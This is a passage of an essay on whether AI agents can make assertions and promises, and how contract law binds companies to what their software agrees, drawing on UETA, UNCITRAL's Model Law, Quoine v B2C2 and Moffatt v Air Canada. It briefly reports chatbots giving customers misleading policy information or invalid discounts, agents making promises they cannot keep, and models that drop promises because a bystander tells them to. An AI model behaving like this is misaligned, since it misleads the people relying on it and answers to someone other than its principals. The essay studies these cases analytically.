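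Williams and Bayne draw part of their evidence from Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions made the models treat false statements as true, and vice versa. This looks at least somewhat like having beliefs. Williams and Bayne accept that chatbots may not be fully sanctionable, but they count this as only one shortfall, since chatbots partly have several other relevant features. A thermometer has hardly any of them, since it can't explain or defend its readings. They think it would seem less absurd to call a thermometer a proto-asserter if it had those abilities.

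Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that speech acts come in degrees, and describe promising and asserting as "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Williams and Bayne seem to have the better account of how children learn to speak, but the consequences for a relying party are still all or nothing. The supplier can't collect 40,000 euros on a proto-acceptance, because either somebody owes the money or nobody does. Similarly, adults who need to rely on what a toddler says generally ask a parent.

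Cappelen and Dever (2021) give a more radical reply in *Making AI Intelligible*. They suspect that existing theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", because they rely on features that merely happen to accompany human communication. They predict that philosophers who abstract away from those features will find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither work out such a theory nor show that it would be better than the existing ones.

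The complaint has some force against the idea that asserters must be conscious. People say that companies make assertions, and sue them for false ones, even though companies aren't conscious. But a company has something of its own to lose, and an AI agent today does not, so the example counts only against the consciousness requirement.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and that researchers could test for such a commitment empirically. Such an agent might well be a suitable target for criticism, and would presumably issue fewer false certificates. It still couldn't compensate anyone, though, because a commitment to honesty doesn't provide the money to do so.

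### What a promise requires

A promise also requires the speaker to do something later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a conversational agent that promises to help if your bicycle breaks down. Unless the agent understands what this involves and can do it, the promise "seems destined to fail". They worried particularly about agents with no memory of what they had said. Many agents now have memory and tools, so whether they can keep a promise depends largely on how the deployer has set them up.

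*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check whether an AI agent could do what it promises. It defines a commitment by six elements: a debtor, a creditor, the action owed, the condition that makes it due, a time limit, and whatever would release the debtor. A commitment is feasible if the agent's tools and the way it runs allow the action to happen in time. Otherwise it is an "empty commitment". Anyone who knows the agent's configuration can identify an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a broken promise comes to light only later.

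A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow" unless the user happens to write tomorrow. Tang and colleagues call this a temporal failure. An agent that offers to email a summary but has no email tool lacks the capability to do so. A promise that a colleague will call back depends on a third party, so it is empty unless the agent can delegate the task. Even a feasible promise needs "anchoring", meaning that the agent uses the relevant tool, for instance by creating the reminder. The check for anchoring is fairly lenient because it requires only a call to the right tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass. All the models Tang and colleagues tested made some feasible promises without anchoring them.

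The purchasing agent's "we accept" also depends on a third party, because the agent has no money and the manufacturer has to pay the promised 40,000 euros. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of promises between autonomous agents, starts from the axiom that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. If an assistant helps to keep a promise, the promise still comes from the principal, who must also promise to obtain the assistance. The person who receives the promise may not know that the assistant exists. On this account, the manufacturer promises payment for the 500 units, and the software is at most an assistant.

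A promiser also has to last until the promise falls due, and a deployer might replace the underlying model several times before then. This need not matter to the creditor if someone records what is owed and ensures that the current model acts on it. Companies similarly remain bound by promises that former employees made on their behalf.

The record should also show to whom the agent owes each promise, because normally only that person can release the agent from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models on this in simulated workplace conversations. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they were made to had released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them they could. Nearly all the models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. An agent can keep the necessary information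 in its own ledger, but it also needs the rule about who may release it from a promise.

An agent could carry out a task reliably without having promised to do it. An alarm clock keeps a record of the time its owner chose, controls its own bell and is still there in the morning, but nobody thinks it has promised to wake anyone. Similarly, when an agent properly schedules a reminder, that may only make it predictable that the software will send it. A promise also requires that somebody owe the user the reminder.

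### Speaking through software

The principal could be the one responsible for what an AI system says. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) compares artificial speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy a bag of flour. She does the talking, but the request is his, and he is responsible for what she says. Nickel proposes assigning responsibility for a machine's speech in much the same way, by law or convention. He allows that in some cases nobody may be responsible.

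Green and Michel apply the idea of proxy speech to a police department whose AI system issues fines for traffic offences. The department implicitly endorses the system's outputs, so the speech acts are the department's. Green and Michel therefore don't need to show that the system has beliefs, intentions or interests. Arora defends another version of the idea. Williams and Bayne say that, on Arora's version, talking clocks and thermometers would also make proxy assertions.

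Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. First, someone chatting with a general-purpose chatbot can't easily identify a principal, because no person chose the words and the developer hasn't endorsed everything the chatbot might output. Second, following Butlin and Viebahn, they argue that "proxy" is ambiguous. A person who reads out someone else's script is only a conduit, but a spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, so she needs all the abilities of an ordinary speaker. Advanced chatbots seem to be more than conduits, but treating them as spokespeople brings back the question of whether they can assert.

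These are serious objections to proxy speech as a general theory of chatbots, but they matter less for agents that act for an identifiable business. The manufacturer set up its purchasing agent to buy things, so it can hardly say that it never meant the agent's acceptances to count. The supplier also doesn't need to know whether the software makes commitments itself or only conveys the manufacturer's, as long as the manufacturer pays.

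The proxy view seems to work better for promises than for assertions. People often let others settle terms for them. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, mentions a landlord who sells his property through an estate agent. The landlord can keep the bargain even if he learns its details only afterwards. Likewise, if the manufacturer authorises its software to accept offers, it can honour an acceptance by paying. But nothing the company does after the review agent has certified can make it true that the agent had read the files. Authorising the agent to speak for it doesn't give the company any grounds for what the agent says. Garcia-Godinez also mentions a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. The jury has reached that verdict before the foreperson speaks, whereas the review agent reports findings that nobody at the company has made.

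*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presses a different objection. When one person tells another something, the commitment runs between the two of them, and the listener can turn to the speaker for reasons. On this view, naming an owner doesn't close the gap, because the listener was dealing with the chatbot. This may be right about conversation, and it is a reasonable complaint from a customer who gets a form letter in place of an explanation. It seems less of a problem for a supplier who wants payment. (Green and Michel themselves doubt that their strategy extends to speech acts in general.)

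*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a gauge with a good record can justify shutting down a boiler. It is more plausible as a claim about testimony, where the listener takes somebody's word for something. The paper also warns against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. This could happen to an employee whose name a company's software prints at the bottom of every certificate. It would be fairer to tell her first what the software will certify and ask for her agreement.

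### Statements that carry their grounds

Another approach is to require evidence. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes that when the stakes are high, an AI system should give a flat yes or no only if it can attach a certificate. This certificate is a structured set of grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge, unlike the review agent's certificate, which is a bare statement. If the system has adequate grounds for exactly one side, it may assert or deny the claim. If it has them for neither side, or for both, it must answer "Undetermined" and explain why.

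He illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot that citizens ask whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt in leasing out oil reserves. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000. Early records show that the alleged benefit was worth between $300,000 and $800,000, so it may or may not meet the threshold. The chatbot also lacks evidence that the secretary received the benefit or gave favourable terms in exchange, so it answers "Undetermined". Later, a congressional committee finds that there was an exchange, and new records narrow the value to between $760,000 and $840,000, which is above the threshold. Because the other conditions are also met, the chatbot may assert that the secretary's conduct was seriously corrupt by the declared standard.

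If the system can show that a quantity lies between *l* and *u*, it may assert that the quantity reaches a threshold *t* when *l* ≥ *t* and deny it when *u* < *t*. Denying the whole allegation is harder, because the system would need grounds that rule out every way the standard could be met. A lack of evidence for corruption isn't enough. Jülich proves that a system which gave a properly certified yes or no in every case would be a procedure for deciding every case. Where no such procedure exists, a system that never answers "Undetermined" must sometimes give verdicts without adequate grounds, unless its operators have quietly excluded the hard cases.

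The review agent's certificate might be a log showing when it opened each file and which passages it relied on. This could be enough if "read" means "opened", but there may be no agreed test for any stricter meaning, and the agent would then have to answer "Undetermined". The company would be tempted to choose the easier standard. In Jülich's example, a citizen accepts the committee's finding and then asks who set the threshold at $500,000, and on what grounds. The manager could similarly ask who decided that opening a file counts as reading it.

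Jülich states explicitly that a certificate supplies grounds for believing a claim but not responsibility for it, and that accepting responsibility does not supply grounds. A wealthy deployer might promise to compensate anyone harmed by a false safety certificate without knowing whether its agent reads the files. An agent with no traceable owner might attach a complete and accurate log. A relying party would then have good reason to believe the agent, but no one to hold responsible if the agent turned out to have left a file unread.

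He holds machines to this standard partly because journalists and experts usually answer for their mistakes, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. So the proposal is most compelling where no principal has come forward. It is still useful where one has, because many people who believe a public verdict will never contest it. But a certificate can accurately cite a corrupt committee. Checking also takes time and money, and an office with a legal deadline for deciding on someone's benefits has to act even when the system returns "Undetermined".

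### If the principal asserts through the system

If AI agents can't assert but their principals assert through them, a regulator need not decide whether machines are conscious. It needs to know who authorised the agent to speak, on what subjects, and whether the relying party could find this out. If nobody authorised the agent, its output is better treated as an instrument reading.

A company that makes statements through an AI agent shouldn't be able to disown a false one by blaming the software. A rule against deliberate falsehood would miss many such cases, because the people at the company may not have meant to deceive anyone. Regulators would do better to ask whether the company had adequate grounds for letting the agent certify statements.

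The wording of certificates would probably have to change too. "I have read every file" is a claim about the person who signs it, and a company can't make it true by asserting it through a program. The company should instead say that its software processed every file and explain what "processed" means. Some relying parties will find this less reassuring than the old wording, and they may be right.

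The proxy view also weakens the four-step argument against letting agents certify. One step of that argument is that whoever exercises the certifying authority must be accountable for the certificate. On the proxy view, the company exercises that authority, and it can be held accountable. Opponents of the practice then need a different objection, such as that a company has little reason to refuse itself a favourable certificate.

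## How contract law binds people to what their software agrees

When the manufacturer's purchasing agent writes "we accept", contract law already treats the manufacturer as making the promise. Courts reached this position without a theory of whether machines can promise. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about automated cryptocurrency trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English cases about simpler machines. In the first, from 1971, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and that a customer accepts by putting money in. In the second, from 2007, insurers had let a program quote prices, accept risks and issue policies using criteria they had set in advance. The court held the insurers to each policy, even while they were unaware that it existed.

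### How a contract forms with nobody aware of it

The main statute in the United States is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model act that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer.

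If the purchasing agent orders 500 units at three in the morning and the supplier's order system confirms a second later, the two companies can have a contract before anyone at either of them knows about the order. Both programs are electronic agents under section 2(6) of the Act, which covers any automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Under section 14(1), electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, that state's version of the section, uses the same words.

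Nobody had this particular order in mind, but the manufacturer consented in advance by setting its agent to work. The Act's drafters take much the same view in a comment on section 14: "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine".

Section 14(2) covers a person who deals with a program. A shopper who clicks "I agree" on a website makes a contract if she was free to refuse and had reason to know that the click would complete the purchase.

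The Act's drafters assumed that a program can do only what its preset programming allows. But they thought that AI might one day produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. Courts may not need to interpret it much more broadly, because it depends on whether a person reviews what the program does. An AI agent that chooses its own suppliers and negotiates prices can meet the definition as easily as a reordering script.

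The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement. It leaves the ordinary law of contract in place, so a contract that two programs form can still fail for any reason that a paper contract could.

### Whose act it is

Section 14 doesn't settle who the parties are. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in a comment that a person's acts include those of an electronic agent, which it calls the person's tool. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the purchasing agent, a computer orders goods when it receives certain inventory information and puts its owner's name on the order. The Conference concedes that the rule may seem obvious, but says it ensures that nobody ascribes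 the order to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine".

Different people may now operate and program the machine. The manufacturer's agent probably runs on a model that an AI company trained, with instructions that the manufacturer's staff wrote. The manufacturer is the more natural candidate, since it gave the agent this task and wants the parts, but the comment doesn't specify which of the two.

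The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 requires that an electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person to be bound (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), 2004). The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, but courts in most states can look to the Uniform Act, which section 7002 allows a state to adopt in place of E-SIGN's general rules. E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent requires only that no individual reviews the action at the time (section 7006(3), reproduced by OpenJurist), so a program can qualify even if somebody reads its log the next morning.

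Businesses also use software that somebody else runs. UNCITRAL (2025) addresses this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as AI agents often do. Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If they have none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and nobody can deny this attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

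UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person with the strongest link to it. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. With Amazon's "Buy For Me", the shopper gets the goods but Amazon controls most of the settings. The shopper is probably still the buyer, because a company that offers a system as a service isn't necessarily the one using it to make a purchase.

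Attribution in this sense only identifies the person behind an output. Under Article 7(4), other law determines what that person owes, which may depend on whether the software made a promise or stated a fact.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a chatbot's statement of fact. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time but got no refund, although an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

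Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

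Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore escape liability for a rare wrong answer, but it would be liable for breaking a contract however careful it had been.

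The review agent's certificate is also a statement of fact, so a manager who relied on it might have to show that the company was careless in letting the agent issue it. Bystanders who never saw the certificate could not show that they relied on it, so they would need a different kind of claim.

### Instrument or common-law agent

Some legal scholars compare AI agents with human ones. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses the common law of agency and economists' work on principals and agents to analyse problems such as loyalty and unequal information. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares the legal and technical ideas of an agent. It finds that both law and computer science have worked on getting an agent to do what its principal wants, but that computer scientists have neglected the third parties who deal with the agent.

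DeMott, who drafted the third Restatement of Agency for the American Law Institute, thinks that borrowing selectively from agency law is risky. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott, in a new article, takes the same view of AI agents as of earlier software. However independently it works, an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and is not the common-law agent of either. A common-law agent owes loyalty to the principal and can be liable for losses to the principal or third parties, so it needs assets of its own.

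But DeMott thinks that agency law's distinction between actual and apparent authority may still be useful. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told the agent to do, and apparent authority to do what the principal has led others to believe the agent may do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to a chatbot that offered a customer an invalid discount code. The business refunded the customer's deposit and cancelled the order. It had never authorised the code, but it had presented the chatbot as its official customer service, and a reasonable customer might have relied on that.

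DeMott suggests that apparent authority could provide "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool in this way. Customers and suppliers can't see what an agent was instructed to do, so it seems unfair to make them bear the loss when it departs from its instructions.

Mik disagrees, because apparent authority depends on what a third party believes about an agent's authority, so the third party has to see the agent and the principal as separate. Someone who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of it as Amazon, and the tribunal in Moffatt's case took much the same view of Air Canada's chatbot. The doctrine is even harder to apply if the software runs in the background or deals only with another program. Mik also suspects that the doctrine is redundant, because if an AI agent is a tool, its user is liable without it.

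Mik seems right about chatbots on a company's own website, but the purchasing agent is a less clear case. If a supplier gets an email from something that introduces itself as the manufacturer's purchasing assistant, it may well see the assistant and the manufacturer as separate entities and wonder how much the assistant is allowed to spend.

The two approaches would usually bind the same company, but they limit its liability differently. Under apparent authority, the manufacturer is bound only by commitments the supplier could reasonably believe the agent was allowed to make. If the agent is simply the manufacturer's instrument, the manufacturer is responsible for whatever it sends and must rely on the law of mistake to avoid the contract.

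Agency law can also create a bad incentive outside contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports Kolt's point that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises. An operator could then avoid liability by failing to control its AI agent. The tribunal's approach in Moffatt's case does not create this incentive, since it made Air Canada responsible for its website whether or not anyone was watching the chatbot.

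### When the software makes a mistake

Section 10 of the Uniform Act deals with changes and errors in messages between the parties. In the drafters' example, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes it to 1,000. The section also covers a buyer who types 1,000 by mistake. It has three rules:

- If the parties agreed on a security procedure and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
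- An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can avoid its effect if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly report the error, return or destroy anything received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
- In every other case, the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake, determine the result.

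The West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error* is one state's enactment of these rules. The parties can't waive the protection for individuals by contract, which gives businesses a reason to add a confirmation screen.

According to the drafters' comment, that protection covers only errors that individuals make. An electronic agent's own error is a "system error", to which the law of mistake usually applies. A shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website without a confirmation screen may therefore have a statutory right to undo the purchase, while a shopper whose AI agent makes the same error may not. The drafters had in mind people dealing with a seller's machine, and few shoppers in 1999 had software that could buy things for them.

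Under the law of mistake, whether a contract is binding can depend on what the other side knew. The Quoine case shows how hard that knowledge is to establish when programs do the trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but did not update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so that program stopped placing new orders. Six days later, very few offers were left to trade ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

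That price came from B2C2, another trading company. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its program to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few market orders. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,093 bitcoin, when the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

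B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract but lost a separate claim for breach of trust. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that a four-judge majority decided the appeal. The majority held that each contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, even though nobody knew of the contract beforehand.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. At common law in Singapore, one party's mistake makes a contract void only if it concerns a term of the contract and the other party actually knew of it. In equity, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine wanted the trial judge to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange, where B2C2 would almost certainly have noticed that the price was 250 times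 too high. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that this comparison was artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs.

The court looked instead at the programmer's state of mind, asking whether Boonen wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept such an offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, would also count, so a trader who notices an error and lets the program keep running can't claim he didn't know. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program working and never saw a real possibility of anyone trading at it. His approach was opportunistic, but not "sinister". According to Asia Law Network, the court also held that the customers were mistaken about how the platform operated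 rather than about a term of the contract.

This reasoning depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case of non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement. Whoever trained the model behind a purchasing agent has probably never heard of the supplier and can't predict what the agent will offer. It makes more sense to examine what the staff who wrote the agent's instructions knew, but an instruction such as "get a good price" reveals very little about that.

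### What a company knows through its software

A court could instead treat the company as knowing whatever its agent knows. Agency law does this with human agents when the facts are material to their duties. DeMott thinks extending the rule to AI agents could "simplify litigation", because outsiders often struggle to prove what a company knew. It could also mean a company is deemed to know everything its agent has processed or might reasonably have inferred. Mik urges caution because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains. "Knowledge" in a neural network's weights is difficult to extract, and people disagree about whether software knows anything.

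Mik's objection is more persuasive for what a model learned in training than for what an agent reads on the job. If the purchasing agent opened a data sheet warning that a part fails above 60 degrees, its log could show that it did. The manufacturer would probably have notice of the warning if a purchasing clerk had opened the same file, and it seems fair to apply the same rule to the software. It would be much less fair to treat the manufacturer as knowing every fact about the part that was in the model's training data.

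*The Phantom Agent* argues that courts routinely infer or impute legal intent as a way to allocate blame and manage risk, and that it has never simply described a person's mental state. Courts could presumably treat knowledge the same way, deciding how much to impute to a company without deciding what its software knows.

Article 8 of the Model Law relies more on what people could reasonably have expected. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output. Article 8 makes an exception if two things are true:

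1. the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action; and
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unexpected.

The other party then can't rely on the action. Countries that enact the Model Law can leave out this exception, because some of the drafters thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. The drafters also considered giving guidance on how to establish a user's state of mind from a system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left that question to judges.

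### Agreeing on the answer in advance

Businesses that trade regularly can agree on their own rules for automated contracting without waiting for courts or legislatures. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer terms that two companies could put in a framework agreement, or that a trading platform could impose on its users. They wrote the terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

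Under the basic term, each company bears the legal effects of what its system does. Another term bars either side from challenging a contract solely because no person supervised the system. The companies can also list which systems are eligible, and each must configure its system to follow any limits in the agreement.

The draft then offers several ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome", which has no settled legal meaning. The companies can define it as an action outside the limits in their agreement, an action that they could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the settings the user gave the system. They can also choose what follows:

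- The user's company is not bound.
- The user's company may object promptly, and the two companies review the action together and may decide to release it.
- The user's company is not bound and must promptly notify the other side, but it may choose to accept the action instead.
- The user's company is not bound if it gives prompt notice, and is bound if it doesn't.

These choices can shift a lot of risk. Article 8 protects a supplier that had no way of knowing about the error. The supplier gives up that protection if it agrees to release the manufacturer whenever the manufacturer's agent departs from its settings, because the supplier usually can't see those settings. If the manufacturer may also choose to keep an unexpected order, it can keep the units when their price has risen since the order and reject them when it has fallen, though the need for prompt notice limits how long it can wait.

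### An order for 5,000 units

Suppose the manufacturer's production plan calls for 500 units at 80 euros each. The purchasing agent misreads the plan and orders 5,000, and the supplier's system confirms the order. The order now costs 400,000 euros instead of 40,000.

The order binds the manufacturer, at least initially. Under the Uniform Act, the two programs can form the contract, and the agent's order counts as the manufacturer's act. Article 7 of the Model Law also attributes the order to the manufacturer, and does not excuse the manufacturer because the quantity was unexpected. The AI company that trained the model is not a party to the sale. The manufacturer might have a claim against that company under their contract with each other, which the Model Law does not affect.

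The manufacturer probably can't avoid the contract by relying on an order limit it never disclosed to the supplier. But if it had told the supplier that the agent could order no more than 1,000 units, the supplier could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had authority to buy 5,000.

Without such a warning, the result depends largely on what the supplier knew. If this was the manufacturer's first order and other customers often buy thousands of units, nothing about it looks odd. If the manufacturer has ordered 500 units every month for three years, a sales manager who sees the new figure ought to ask about it. The drafters' comments on the Uniform Act refer to the Restatement, under which a mistaken party can avoid a contract if it didn't bear the risk of the mistake and the other party had reason to know of it. The main outcomes would probably be these:

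| Rules that apply | Supplier had no reason to suspect an error | Sales manager realised and kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| US law of mistake | The order probably stands | The manufacturer can probably avoid the order |
| Singapore common law | The order stands | The order is void, because the mistake concerns a term, the quantity |
| UNCITRAL, article 8 | The order stands | The supplier can't rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it |
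| ELI draft terms releasing a company from orders outside its own settings, with prompt notice | The manufacturer can escape the order | The manufacturer can escape the order |

The manufacturer might fail the test in article 8 even if the sales manager kept quiet. If its agent had confused quantities twice before and nobody had fixed it, the supplier could argue that a third error was to be expected. Arguing that AI agents make mistakes in general would be weaker, because the test concerns this particular action in its circumstances.

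The case is hardest when nobody at the supplier saw the order. A court following Quoine would ask what the supplier's programmer had in mind, and a programmer who wrote a routine to confirm orders was probably not planning to exploit anyone's mistake. That test favours suppliers who automate everything and never check the orders. Under article 8, a court could ask what a reasonable supplier in the same position would have known. Three years of identical orders in the supplier's own database would count against the supplier, and it seems reasonable to expect software that can confirm an order to compare it with the last one.

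A security procedure could also help the manufacturer under section 10 of the Uniform Act. Suppose the companies had agreed that the manufacturer would send a separate daily total and that the supplier would check each order against it. If the manufacturer sent the correct total of 500 and the supplier skipped the check, the manufacturer would have a good case for avoiding the order. The drafters' example of a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 suggests that the section covers more than transmission errors, which would weaken any argument by the supplier that the agent's order was transmitted correctly.

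A successful challenge would undo the whole order rather than reduce it to 500 units, so the manufacturer would have to place a new order for the parts it needs. If the challenge fails, the manufacturer can take all 5,000 units or refuse some and pay damages. If the supplier could resell the 4,500 surplus units for only 62 euros each, the price in the earlier example, refusing them would cost the manufacturer about 81,000 euros, compared with 360,000 euros to buy them.

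### The person whom the law presupposes

None of these rules depends on whether the purchasing agent could explain the order, pay for it or suffer a penalty. UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", yet the commitment still binds the manufacturer. Contract law therefore gives little support to the idea that an agent must itself be accountable before it can commit anyone, though it does require an accountable person behind the software.

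The supplier must be able to find that person. Section 9 of the Uniform Act allows the supplier to use any kind of evidence to prove whose act an order was, including evidence that a security procedure worked, but it still needs some evidence. If the order came from an anonymous account and nobody admits to running the agent, the supplier may have no one to sue. Technical proof of an agent's authority could help, and some people would go further and make the agent itself a legal person.

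The manufacturer also needs enough money to pay. A rule of attribution can make a company that has only 50,000 euros liable for 400,000, and the supplier will then lose most of what it is owed.

An agent that can bind a company may still need a person's approval first. Article 5 of the Model Law prevents a challenge based solely on the fact that no person reviewed the agent's action, but the guide allows for laws that restrict automated systems and contracts that require a person to take part. The manufacturer and the supplier could agree that an order above 100,000 euros has no effect until a named manager approves it. If the agent then ordered 5,000 units instead of 500, the manager would have a chance to notice the error before the order took effect.

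## Which certifications require a person's signature

A manufacturer and a supplier can decide whether a manager must approve large orders, and contract law will generally enforce an order made between two programs without that approval. People who issue certificates have less freedom, because a regulator, a profession or the recipient of the certificate has usually decided who may sign it. Some of these bodies let software do nearly all the work of preparing a certificate but do not let it sign.

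### Software drafts and a person signs

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Its developers accept code that AI tools have written, but each change must carry a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a contributor's name and email address. With that line, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the project adopted in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies one of these things:

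- she created the contribution, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence;
- it builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as she knows, gives her that right; or
- someone who certified one of these things gave it to her, and she hasn't changed it.

The contributor agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and her sign-off indefinitely. The certificate covers where the code came from but not whether it works.

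The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. An agent may find and reproduce a bug, then write and describe a fix, but it must never send anything itself. The person submitting the work must review all the code, check the licensing, sign, and take full responsibility. Contributors can name the tool in a separate "Assisted-by" tag, which is not a certification.

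The documentation doesn't explain the legal point, which isn't obvious. If a company can make a contract through software, it could presumably also certify through software that it has the right to submit its own code. A person may also sign without good grounds for the certification. A model may have reproduced somebody's copyrighted function from its training data, and the developer who asked for the code has few ways of finding out. The signature mostly makes someone accountable if the problem is discovered.

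Requiring a person's signature also limits how much anyone can submit. The Linux kernel's maintainers, who review incoming changes, already lose a lot of time to unverified bug reports. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the kernel's documentation, says contributors should disclose the tools they used and must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers can reject their work without reviewing it in detail. A person who has to understand each patch can't responsibly sign all the patches an agent could write overnight, which could number in the hundreds, by the next morning.

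The American Arbitration Association, which runs a private alternative to lawsuits, divides the work in a similar way. According to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the software has summarised them accurately. The software then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator, who is responsible for catching the software's errors, reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award, which binds the parties.

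Both sides must opt in. The Association started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and in early testing, cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. The parties could in principle agree to accept whatever the software decides, as two traders accept the output of their pricing programs, but the Association doesn't offer this. One practical reason may be that the winner sometimes needs a court to enforce the award, and many arbitration laws, including UNCITRAL's model law, require the arbitrator's signature.

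### Certificates that no person signs

Other certificates come from software alone, and billions of people rely on them every day. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to that web address. A certification authority, an organisation whose certificates browsers accept, vouches for this. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues certificates automatically:

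1. Software on the web server requests a certificate for an address.
2. The authority's software replies with a random code.
3. The server publishes the code at an agreed place on the site, or in the public records for the domain.
4. The authority's software looks for the code from several points on the internet and, if it finds it, signs the certificate.

Nobody at the authority reads the application. The certificate confirms only that whoever applied controlled the address at the time, so a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it.

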